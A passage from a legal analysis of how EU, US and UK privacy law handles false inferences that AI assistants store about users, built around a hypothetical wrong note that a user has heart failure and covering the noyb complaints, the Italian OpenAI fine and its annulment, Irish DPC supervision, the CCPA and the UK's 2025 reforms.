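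Other GDPR duties deal with gradual effects better because they apply to the processing as a whole. The company must keep its notes accurate from the first day. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 also requires the company to assess the impact in advance, and the assessment can cover what a false note would do over a year. But the company doesn't normally have to publish the assessment, so Ana would depend on a regulator asking to see it.

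### Reasons to keep Article 22 narrow

Extending Article 22 to everyday recommendations would have awkward results. Because the Court treats the article as a prohibition, a company would need explicit consent, a specific law or strict contractual necessity for each kind of personalised answer. The tighter limits on health data would apply even when a user with diabetes asked for a suitable dinner. Most companies would probably add another consent screen, which users would click through.

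Human intervention could also make privacy worse. An employee reviewing why the assistant had recommended the river might have to read Ana's conversations about her father. Regulators would have less time for the automated refusals of credit, work and benefits that the article was meant to control. A user who only wants a false note removed can already ask for correction without proving any significant effect.

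These objections are convincing for individual replies. They are much weaker when an adult loses access to a service because of an age estimate, since that is a single outcome an employee can review without reading months of chats. They also don't justify leaving users without an explanation. Article 15 could give people information about the logic of a lasting profile even where Article 22 doesn't prohibit its use, because the phrase "at least in those cases" in Article 15 leaves room for disclosure in other cases. Ana would then learn that the assistant avoids hills because of her supposed heart failure, and she could have the note corrected.

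## What regulators and courts have done about AI assistants

No European regulator or court appears to have ruled on a false saved memory or a false line in a background profile, so Ana would have no precedent to cite if she complained to a regulator about the note "User has heart failure". The nearest cases are complaints about false statements in ChatGPT's replies, and none of them seems to have led to a decision yet. Authorities' decisions so far mainly concern how companies train their models, what they tell users and whether they check users' ages.

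### Complaints about false replies

In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint didn't name him, but Max Schrems confirmed it was him, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to tell him what data it held about him.

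OpenAI refused the complainant's request for a correction. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company replied that it could only filter or block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, and that this would block everything about him. It also argued that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". noyb says that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients in response to his access request.

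OpenAI's defence on correction would not work for a stored note, so the complaint's access claim matters more to Ana. If an authority decided how much a company must reveal about the origin of a statement its system generated, the ruling could also help users find out where a line in a background profile came from.

The authorities have spent most of their time on procedure. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and warned that it would send the complaint to Ireland if this failed. OpenAI then answered the access request, but noyb thought the answer was still incomplete. In July the authority declared a letter from OpenAI confidential, and later conceded that it wasn't, having already sent noyb the full text. In September it concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's DPC passed the complaint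 to one of its complaint-handling units on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it. The case was still pending in late 2025.

The second complaint concerns a far more harmful statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT was right about his home town and that he has three sons, and noyb says the age gap it gave between the two supposed victims was close to the real one.

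When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him what noyb calls a "template-answer". By the time noyb complained to the Norwegian authority in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about a person, and it no longer told the false story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) contends that the false data may still be inside the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as much as to data it shows people.

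This argument is stronger for a background profile than for Holmen's case, because the company can read the sentences in a profile, whereas nobody has shown that the model's weights contain the murder story in any form.

The DPC has since taken over Holmen's complaint as lead authority. It was still handling the case in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Jansen argues that an invented statement about someone is personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. The story about Holmen would pass that test because it mixed invention with true details about him. Ana's note would also pass, since nothing distinguishes it from the true entries in her file.

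A third complaint about false biographical details came from security researcher Lukasz Olejnik in August 2023. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, the Polish authority opened an investigation the following month. No decision had appeared by March 2026.

All three complaints are about ChatGPT's answers to anyone who asks about a particular person, not about what it records about its own user. A ruling could still help Ana if it explained which "reasonable steps" the maker of a language model must take against false statements, since the same duty applies to stored notes.

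### Italy's fine on OpenAI

According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian authority, the Garante, was the only European authority to have published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

The Garante's case against OpenAI began with a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check. Accuracy was one of the Garante's concerns, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the later decision that fined OpenAI, mentions that some of the information ChatGPT provided did not match the facts, so the personal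 data OpenAI processed were inaccurate.

Accuracy was no longer among the charges when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists five alleged breaches:

- OpenAI did not report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- It had no legal basis for training its models.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
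- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It did not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet to teach people how to object to the use of their data for training. It said it had considered the company's cooperative attitude when setting the fine (Garante Privacy, 2024). Even if the decision had stood, it would not have resolved any questions about false statements.

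OpenAI asked the Tribunale di Roma (2026) to annul the fine and the campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. It raised ten grounds, and the court needed only the first, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. The dates, as PPC Land (2026) sets them out, explain why:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
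| 11 April 2023 | It suspends the order and sets conditions |
| 26 January 2024 | It formally accuses OpenAI of breaching the GDPR |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the Irish subsidiary and becomes lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts the decision imposing the fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the decision |

The Garante argued that breaches completed before 15 February 2024 remained within its jurisdiction, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing breaches. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main establishment in an EU country before there is a final decision in a case, the case moves to that country's authority.

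The Garante pointed out that the opinion deals "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court also thought that the Garante's approach would reverse the proper order of questions, because a court would have to determine the kind of breach before deciding who could investigate it. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, which the court took as support for its reading.

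The reasoning is clear and easy to apply, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by setting up in another country before the investigation ends. The court made no finding that OpenAI had done so for that purpose.

The judgment does not decide whether the alleged breaches occurred, and the DPC can still pursue them. When the court ruled in March, it had not published its reasons, and the Garante said it could not yet assess whether to appeal. The court published its reasons on 28 May, and no appeal seems to have been reported since.

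### Replika and Character.AI

In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It again objected to the legal basis, the privacy information and the lack of age checks. The Garante fined the maker of Character.AI, where people chat with artificial characters, €158,000. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* attributes this fine to failures in protecting data and minors.

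Companion chatbots are a likely source of disputes about false memories, because people use them for long personal conversations and expect to be remembered. Neither fine appears to have concerned false memories. A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the argument that succeeded against the OpenAI fine.

### Belgium's distinction between ordinary and sensitive chats

The Belgian data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données, APD) came closer to addressing inferences in a decision it published on 17 November 2026. Users of an app for creating personalised chatbots had complained that the company had no valid legal basis for using their conversations to train and run the chatbots. The authority's *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* explains that the APD divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data and reached a different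 result for each.

The company could rely on its legitimate interests for ordinary data. The authority accepted that training made the chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, that users could reasonably expect it, and that the company had several safeguards in place. However, the company needed explicit consent for sensitive data and did not have it. The authority's examples of sensitive data include data from which someone could infer facts about a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs, which is consistent with the Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9.

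The company had also told users too little about what it did with their conversations. It fixed its privacy policy for ordinary data during the procedure. The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to make its training on sensitive data, and what it tells users about that training, comply with the GDPR. After that, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of these two failings that remains. The parties have 30 days to appeal, so the decision may not be final.

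The distinction will be hard to apply to conversations, since harmless messages can reveal an illness when read together. On ordinary data, though, the decision is fairly favorable to companies. If an authority applied the same reasoning to memories, a company could keep notes on a user's taste in music without asking first, but the user could object to them under Article 21. The company would still need explicit consent to keep a note such as "User has heart failure". The authority did not have to consider whether a chatbot's conclusions about its users were true, because the complaint was about the company's right to use the conversations at all.

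### Ireland's supervision before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees more of the assistants that Europeans use than any other regulator, but it works mostly through discussions with companies. It reports discussing about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the products included language models, agents and personalisation tools. Most of these discussions ended in recommendations.

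*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on its supervision of AI, describes that supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The aim is to influence a product's design and find serious risks before the product reaches the European market. Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, told a conference in Dublin that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies, and that 79% of that work concerns generative AI (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

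Transparency and companies' use of legitimate interests as a basis for training stood out in the DPC's findings. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Companies sometimes had a reason to disclose little. For instance, criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they learned how it worked.

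The DPC also told companies that they must inform people before processing their data, even if they explain the processing afterwards. On this view, listing a note about Ana on a settings page after the assistant has written it would not be enough. The DPC warned against notices that are hard to find or that belong to features people don't use.

The DPC's report has separate parts on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The DPC may have raised the problem of false notes about users with individual companies, but the significant improvements it announced did not include accuracy.

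On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) addressed assistants that connect to other services in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). According to the statement, several companies had planned to train their models on data that an agent or personalised tool extracts from users' private messages, but committed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion, partly because the people who write to a user may not know that an agent can read their messages. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data.

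These commitments protect Ana's father better than any consent from Ana could. If he emails her about his heart failure and she has connected her inbox to an assistant, a company bound by such a commitment may not train a model on his email. But the DPC limited its statement to training. The commitments would not prevent the assistant from reading the email, attributing the illness to Ana and storing a note about it. The DPC says it will keep examining other data protection issues with agents and personalised tools, which could include this one.

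### Why the cases end up in Dublin

OpenAI told its European users that an Irish company would provide ChatGPT to them from February 2024. Since then, a complaint about ChatGPT filed in Vienna or Oslo has normally gone to Ireland's data protection regulator.

noyb tried to avoid this in Holmen's case. It directed the complaint only at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the language model. It had found 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support. Olejnik had also kept his complaint out of Ireland, partly because of its timing and partly because the Irish company lacked decision-making powers.

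The GDPR gives the argument some support. It normally defines a company's main establishment as its central administration in the Union, or another establishment there if the company decides at that one how and why to process data. A sales office would not obviously qualify. But the argument doesn't seem to have persuaded the authorities, since the DPC took over Holmen's complaint within about three months. The judge in Rome treated the DPC's formal recognition of the Irish company as the turning point.

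The lead-authority system can benefit users as well as companies. If the DPC ordered OpenAI to check every note against the conversation before saving it, the order could protect users across the Union at once. Without a lead authority, OpenAI might face different demands in each country, and users in countries with small or slow authorities might get no protection. But a delay in Dublin holds up action across the Union. The Cross-Border Data Forum piece recounts that, soon after the Italian fine, an official from another country said its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it never appeared.

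Other authorities can object once the DPC has drafted a decision. In its case on WhatsApp's privacy information, several objected to the draft, and the EDPB required a much higher fine, which came to €225 million in 2021. The EDPB can also order the DPC to investigate further. The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025) reported that the EU's General Court had confirmed this power in a dispute over complaints that noyb brought against Meta in 2018. But neither safeguard helps much until the DPC has produced a draft.

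### The dispute over Ireland's approach

Critics accuse the DPC of protecting the companies it regulates. noyb says that only 0.6% of the fines the DPC imposed on large technology companies were ever collected. Critics also point out that one of its three commissioners, appointed in 2025, had worked for Meta for nearly eight years.

The figure on fines is weaker evidence than it looks because companies have appealed against billions of euros in penalties, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has to wait for the courts. The DPC accounted for almost half of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines recorded across the European Economic Area in 2025, but nearly all of its share came from one decision against TikTok.

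Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is more fairly criticised for how it handles individual complaints. In 2025 it received 315 valid cross-border complaints and concluded 208, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. It also submitted 163 amicable resolutions (settlements between the company and the complainant) to the procedure for cooperation between authorities, 41% more than the year before. In Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, the campaigner Eoin Dubsky accuses the DPC of misusing such settlements. He argues that if it finds no merit in a complaint, it should decide so formally "so that it can be challenged".

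The Data Protection Commission (DPC) maintains in its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist", and its defenders can point to changes it obtained without fines. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on public posts by European adults. When it went ahead almost a year later, it had improved its notices and objection process, removed identifying details from data and added filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the DPC went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum, which is otherwise critical of European enforcement, credits the DPC with both results.

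Supervision before launch could work well for false memories about users, since few users will discover them and even fewer will sue. A regulator that reviews a memory feature in advance can ask how often it attributes a relative's illness to the user, whether the company tests for this error, and what happens after a user deletes a note. A fine three years later can't help the people whose profiles were wrong in the meantime.

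A recommendation to one company doesn't bind its competitors, and it gives users nothing to rely on when they complain. It also leaves the DPC's reading of the law untested, because courts review a decision only if someone challenges it. After several years of supervision covering roughly 180 products, users still have no ruling on how accurate an assistant's notes about them must be. The DPC could issue one while continuing to supervise, since it already has suitable complaints from Schrems and Holmen.

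Moving cases back to national authorities would not guarantee faster results. Portugal's authority, where Ana would file her complaint, opened 3,201 proceedings in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling €47,000. PPC Land attributes this partly to a procedure that still requires people to submit documents as paper originals and copies.

### What would happen to Ana's complaint

If Ana complained about her note today, the company would probably delete or correct it promptly. The DPC could then treat the matter as settled, which would not help the next user with a false note. This may be one reason no decision on a false memory has appeared. Another may be that many users can delete a saved note themselves.

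A complaint about a background profile would be harder to settle this way, especially if the same error kept returning or the company refused to hand over the full text. Such a complaint could start with the right of access. William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year*, on the DPC's work in 2025, notes that the authority reprimanded organisations for mishandling access requests, so Ana would be raising an issue it has acted on before.

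Ana could also sue in Portugal without waiting for the DPC. The lead authority system divides work between regulators and doesn't bind courts in the same way, as the Cologne court showed when it ruled on Snapchat's chatbot at the request of a German consumer organisation. The Portuguese court could ask the Court of Justice what the duty of accuracy requires of a note that a language model wrote. But Ana would have to bear the cost and risk of the case herself, and the note mostly affects where she goes walking.

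## How the law treats inferences in the United States and the United Kingdom

If Ana lived in California instead of Portugal, she could rely on a statute that explicitly mentions inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) gives the state's residents rights over the information that larger businesses hold about them, and voters added a right to correct that information in 2020. No general privacy statute covers the whole United States, so Ana would have different rights over the note "User has heart failure" in Los Angeles, Minneapolis and Seattle. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the European Union, but Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in 2025.

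### What California counts as personal information

The CCPA covers information that relates to, describes or could reasonably be linked with a particular consumer or household. Its listed examples include inferences that a business draws from other listed information "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes and similar traits. The statute's text appears in *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation.

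The Act defines an inference as the derivation of "information, data, assumptions, or conclusions" from facts, evidence or another source. Assumptions can be wrong, so the definition can cover false inferences. The Act also exempts some "truthful information that is a matter of public concern", but a company can't use this exception for a false inference.

The assistant derived Ana's note from her message, even if it did so badly. This answers the objection a company might raise that an invented note isn't drawn from anything. The list of examples is also open-ended, and a statement about Ana's heart stored under her account describes her whether or not it counts as an inference.

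### The Attorney General's opinion

In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's Attorney General and one of his deputies (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concluded that people can see inferences that a business generates about them internally. The opinion was the official answer to a question from Kevin Kiley, a member of the state legislature. A business must disclose an inference if it drew the inference from the kinds of information listed in the California Consumer Privacy Act and used it to create a profile, which Bonta and Lee take to mean predicting a significant characteristic of the consumer. This applies whether the underlying facts came from the consumer, a data broker or public records.

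The opinion contrasts this with a business that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. The business need not disclose this inference because it hasn't used it to predict anything about the customer. The company would have to disclose Ana's note, because the assistant keeps it and uses it to decide which walks will suit her. A guess that affects one reply and is not kept is harder to classify, because it does predict something about her but the company may have nothing left to disclose.

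One of the two counterarguments in Kiley's request was that the Act gives access only to information a business has "collected", and that a business creates inferences rather than collecting them. Bonta and Lee replied that the right covers information collected *about* the consumer, which is broader than information collected *from* the consumer.

The other counterargument was trade secrecy. Businesses had raised it repeatedly while the Attorney General was drafting regulations, but none had given a concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. According to the opinion, an algorithm may be secret, but the Act requires a business to disclose only the algorithm's inferences about the person who asks. A business that withholds an inference must explain why and ultimately prove that the inference is a trade secret. A blanket claim that it is "proprietary" is not enough.

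The opinion's only mention of false inferences is a footnote on how wrong or outdated labels, such as pregnancy or addiction, can be especially painful. California courts give such opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) let a company answer an access request through a self-service page only if the page "fully discloses" what the person is entitled to see. A summary that omits details of a background profile would not meet that standard. The answer covers the previous twelve months by default, but Ana can ask for data going back to January 2022 unless retrieving it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

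### Correcting a disputed note

The CCPA has no general duty of accuracy like the one in Article 5 of the GDPR, so the company doesn't have to act until Ana notices the error and asks for a correction. California's rules for handling that request are more specific than Europe's.

The company must weigh the "totality of the circumstances", including the kind of information, how the company obtained it and what documents support it. It may reject her claim if it finds that the note is more likely than not accurate. That finding would be hard to defend here, because whether Ana has heart failure is an objective matter, the company's only source is a language model's reading of one message, and that message says the patient is her father. The company may demand documents from Ana only if she needs them to rebut its own, so it would have little reason to ask for a doctor's letter.

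A consumer's word may be enough to have information corrected if the business is not its source and has nothing to support it. This rule works well for a record bought from a data broker. But an assistant's maker generated the note itself, so the maker is arguably the source, and the user would then lose the benefit of the rule even though a model's guess deserves no more trust than a broker's file. This would most affect the ChatGPT user with the recorded fear of failure, because his own word is his only evidence. He could still use the general test. Under that test, companies must consider whether information is "objective" or "subjective", but subjective information is not excluded from correction.

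California's regulations also require a company to ensure that corrected information "remains corrected", a requirement the GDPR doesn't state as explicitly. In the regulations' example, a business that receives regular updates from data brokers must stop the next update from overwriting a correction. A system that rebuilds a background profile from old chats can also undo a correction. If Ana's supposed illness reappeared after she had corrected it, the regulator could count the company's failure to prevent this as evidence that it hadn't complied with her request.

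The company may delete a disputed note instead of correcting it if the deletion doesn't harm Ana or she agrees to it. If the company refuses to correct health information, she can add a statement of up to 250 words to her record and require the company to make the statement available to anyone to whom it discloses the disputed information.

### Deletion and health data

The right to delete has been narrower. The regulations define it as covering information that the business collected *from* the consumer, which the Attorney General's opinion distinguished from information collected *about* her. On a literal reading, Ana could require the company to delete her recipe request but not the conclusion it drew from that request. She could often get the conclusion deleted by asking for a correction, since the company may respond by deleting it.

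This limit may not last. In September 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency announced a new law on deletion rights by State Senator Josh Becker (*California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). If the law extends deletion to everything a business holds about a person, whatever its source, it will cover inferred notes too.

California regulates health data much less strictly than Article 9 of the GDPR does. A company may generally store it without asking first, and the consumer can tell the company to limit its use, broadly to what an average consumer would expect from the service. The company could reply that people expect an assistant to take a heart condition into account when it suggests walks, so Ana would do better to dispute the note itself.

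The category covers information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health", and its wording does not exclude inferences. The Act's definition of neural data, which comes from measuring the nervous system, expressly excludes anything inferred from other information. This difference suggests that the legislature did not mean to exclude inferences from the health category.

### Personal information inside AI systems

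Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, amended California law to specify that personal information can exist in various formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier draft that went further by naming "the model weights of artificial neural networks".

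In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024), the agency's deputy director of policy, advised its board to support the bill. She thought it restated existing law, which already required companies to respond to requests to access, correct or delete personal information in AI systems. As an example of the risk, she cited researchers at Indiana University who gave ChatGPT's programming interface some names and email addresses of *New York Times* reporters and could then get it to produce such details. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had opposed an earlier version of the bill.

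The Act's final wording leaves the status of model weights open. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the Act refers to "systems" without defining them. A system can include the interface and filters around a model. The paper also cites a legislative analysis suggesting that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person's data out of training, training the model further, or changing its parameters directly.

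If a filter is enough, California has avoided deciding whether a model's weights contain personal information, a question on which Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB disagree. A company would only have to stop the system from producing information about Ana. However, Francis and colleagues note that the filter has to keep some personal information to recognise what it should block. If a regulator decided that the model itself contains personal information, a filter might not satisfy a deletion request, and selling a model could carry the same duties as selling a large database of personal information.

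The amendment matters little for Ana's saved note, which is ordinary text, but it could matter if the company trained a model on the note. A model that can generate a false claim that anyone has an illness is "capable of outputting" one about Ana, even if it learned nothing about her in training. The amendment doesn't make clear whether it covers such a model.

### California's rules on automated decisions

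The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) unanimously approved rules on automated decision-making on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Their final approval was announced on 23 September, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

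California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a "significant decision". Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This part of the test resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 22 has an open-ended threshold, whereas California limits significant decisions to those about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

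| Use of the note or profile | Covered by California's rules? |
|---|---|
| The assistant recommends a flat walk | No |
| A clinic's assistant refuses Ana an appointment | Probably, as a denial of healthcare |
| A lender's software refuses her a loan | Yes, without real human review |
| An insurer's software rejects her | Apparently not, since insurance is not on the list |
| The system mistakes an adult for a minor and restricts her account | Generally not |
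| The company uses the note to choose an advertisement | No, the rules exclude advertising |

The omission of insurance is striking because insurers could obviously use a note about heart failure. The CCPA also leaves data that insurers use in insurance transactions to the state's Insurance Code.

Where the rules apply, the business must tell people beforehand how it will use the technology. It must let them opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, or another exception applies. People can also ask how the system processed their information and what part its output played in the decision. The business may leave trade secrets out of its answer.

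The rules on risk assessments are more likely to affect an assistant's maker. A business must assess the risks before it processes sensitive personal information, and it has until the end of 2027 to assess processing already under way. This requirement would cover notes on users' health but not notes on their taste in music. An employer would also need an assessment if it used software to infer its workers' health or reliability from systematic observation, which might include monitoring their chats with an office assistant. The regulator and the Attorney General can demand the full report, which the business must provide within 30 days.

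Ana couldn't sue over any of this herself, because the CCPA lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches. The regulator and the Attorney General enforce the rest. She could send the regulator a sworn complaint, and it would have to tell her in writing what it had done in response and why.

### Other states

About twenty states have general privacy laws. Most give residents rights to access, correct and delete their data, and leave enforcement to the attorney general. Some are stronger than California's on particular points. Virginia's right to delete, for instance, covers data a company has obtained about a person as well as data the person provided.

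Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that led to a decision about matters such as credit, housing, insurance, employment or healthcare. The company must explain why the profiling produced that result and, if feasible, what the person could have done to get a different one. The person can also review the data used and, if the data were inaccurate, have them corrected and the decision reconsidered.

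This remedy suits invented attributes well because it addresses the consequence of a false fact as well as the fact itself. If a Minnesota insurer that the Act covers rejected Ana because of her supposed heart failure, it would have to reconsider her application after the note was corrected. The remedy wouldn't help with decisions about walks, which are not among those listed.

Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025, effective 1 July 2026. Under the amended law, the right of access expressly includes inferences that a company has derived from a person's data. People can also question the results of some profiling.

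Colorado's privacy rules have a separate category for "sensitive data inferences", which include conclusions about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. A company generally needs consent to make them. It can make them about adults without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company uses the inference only for that purpose, does not share it, and deletes it within 24 hours. An assistant could therefore use this exception to take a user's apparent illness into account in a reply and then discard the conclusion, but not to store "User has heart failure" for a month.

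Colorado also has new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, the day California's deadline expires. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the new law, SB 26-189, is narrower than the state's better-known AI Act of 2024, which it replaced and which never took effect.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 probably gives Ana her best claim in the United States. Its definition of health data includes information that a company infers from non-health data, including with machine learning, and uses to associate someone with a health condition. The company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary for a service the person has requested. Unlike most privacy statutes, the Act also lets people sue, through the state's consumer protection law. They have to show injury to their business or property, however, and a year of unnecessarily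 flat walks is unlikely to qualify. The Act gives people a right to have their data deleted but no right to have them corrected.

### What federal law supplies

US federal privacy law developed sector by sector. Bonta and Lee list separate statutes for healthcare providers and insurers, for financial institutions, and for online services that collect information from children under 13. The health privacy law, HIPAA, does not generally apply to a company that offers an assistant directly to the public, even if users tell the assistant about their illnesses.

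The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 contains the closest US equivalent to the GDPR's duty of accuracy. Consumer reporting agencies, which supply information about people for decisions on credit, insurance or employment, must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. People can dispute errors and sue. A company that sold insurers its AI assistant's estimates of users' health might become a consumer reporting agency, but a company that used the assistant's notes only to personalise replies would not.

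Even then, Ana might have trouble suing in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses to claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because an inaccurate entry that stayed in the agency's files had not caused them concrete harm.

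A false memory usually stays in the company's files too. Ana could argue that her case differs because the assistant acts on the note every time she asks for a walk, while the flags in *TransUnion* had no effect on people whose reports nobody requested. She would still need to identify a real harm, whereas in the EU her right to have the note corrected does not depend on harm.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promised that its assistant would not remember health information and the assistant remembered it anyway, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. It would have a weaker case if the company had promised nothing about accuracy. In 2023 the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI that included questions about false statements ChatGPT had made about people, but the investigation has not led to a public ruling on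 those statements.

Congress has repeatedly considered a general privacy law without passing one. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have covered "derived data", including inferences and predictions, and given people rights to access, correct and delete them. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. One recurring dispute is whether a federal law should override stronger state laws. A national right to correction would help Ana little if it replaced California's requirement that corrected information stay corrected.

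### The United Kingdom's changes

The UK GDPR still has the broad definition of personal data, the duty of accuracy and the rights to access, rectification and erasure. *Nowak* and *YS* remain part of UK law because the Court of Justice decided them before the UK left the EU. The court's more recent judgments on credit scores, medicine orders and false advertisements don't bind UK courts, though judges may take them into account.

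Article 22 in effect prohibited significant automated decisions, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may now make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal bases, including its legitimate interests, but it must tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

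The prohibition still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, which need either explicit consent or a sufficient basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. A company could therefore rely on legitimate interests to restrict an adult whom its system mistook for a minor, if it provided the safeguards, but not to reject Ana because of a recorded heart condition.

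That makes it important to know when a guess about health counts as health data. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, the answer depends partly on certainty. An inference that a company can draw with reasonable confidence is likely to be special category data, while an educated guess is not, unless the company uses it to treat someone differently. The Court of Justice has set a lower threshold for the EU. Ana's note should qualify under either approach, since the assistant stores the illness as a fact and changes its advice because of it. A profile that only suggests an illness might count as health data in the EU but not in the UK.

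The ICO's guidance on accuracy is unusually useful for assistants. Under the guidance, an opinion is not inaccurate merely because the person it describes disagrees with it or because it later proves wrong. But the record has to make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. If the opinion turns out to be based on inaccurate data, the organisation should record that too.

The ICO applies similar reasoning to AI. It says that when a system's output is a statistically informed guess, the records should identify it as a guess and include its source. A company that stored "Possibly has heart failure; inferred from one request for recipes" rather than "User has heart failure" would have a reasonable defence, at least until Ana corrected it. Labelling guesses is an inexpensive way to comply, though it would not help much if the assistant treated a possible illness the same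 as a confirmed one.

In December 2024, after a consultation on generative AI, the ICO concluded that how accurate a model must be depends on what people use it for. A tool that helps game designers invent stories need not produce accurate statements, but one that summarises customers' complaints must get the customers' details right. An assistant's memory is much closer to the second tool, because it summarises what users have said so that later replies can rely on it. The ICO also wants developers to tell users how accurate a system is and to prevent uses for which it isn't accurate enough.

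The 2025 Act also confirms that a company need only make a reasonable and proportionate search when someone asks for her data. This could limit requests for traces of an inference scattered across old logs, but a company would have little excuse for withholding a profile that the assistant retrieves within seconds. Ana could complain to the ICO or sue for compensation, including for distress.

### The three systems compared

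| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does legislation name inferences? | No, but the general definition can cover them | Yes in California and some other states | No, but the regulator's guidance discusses them |
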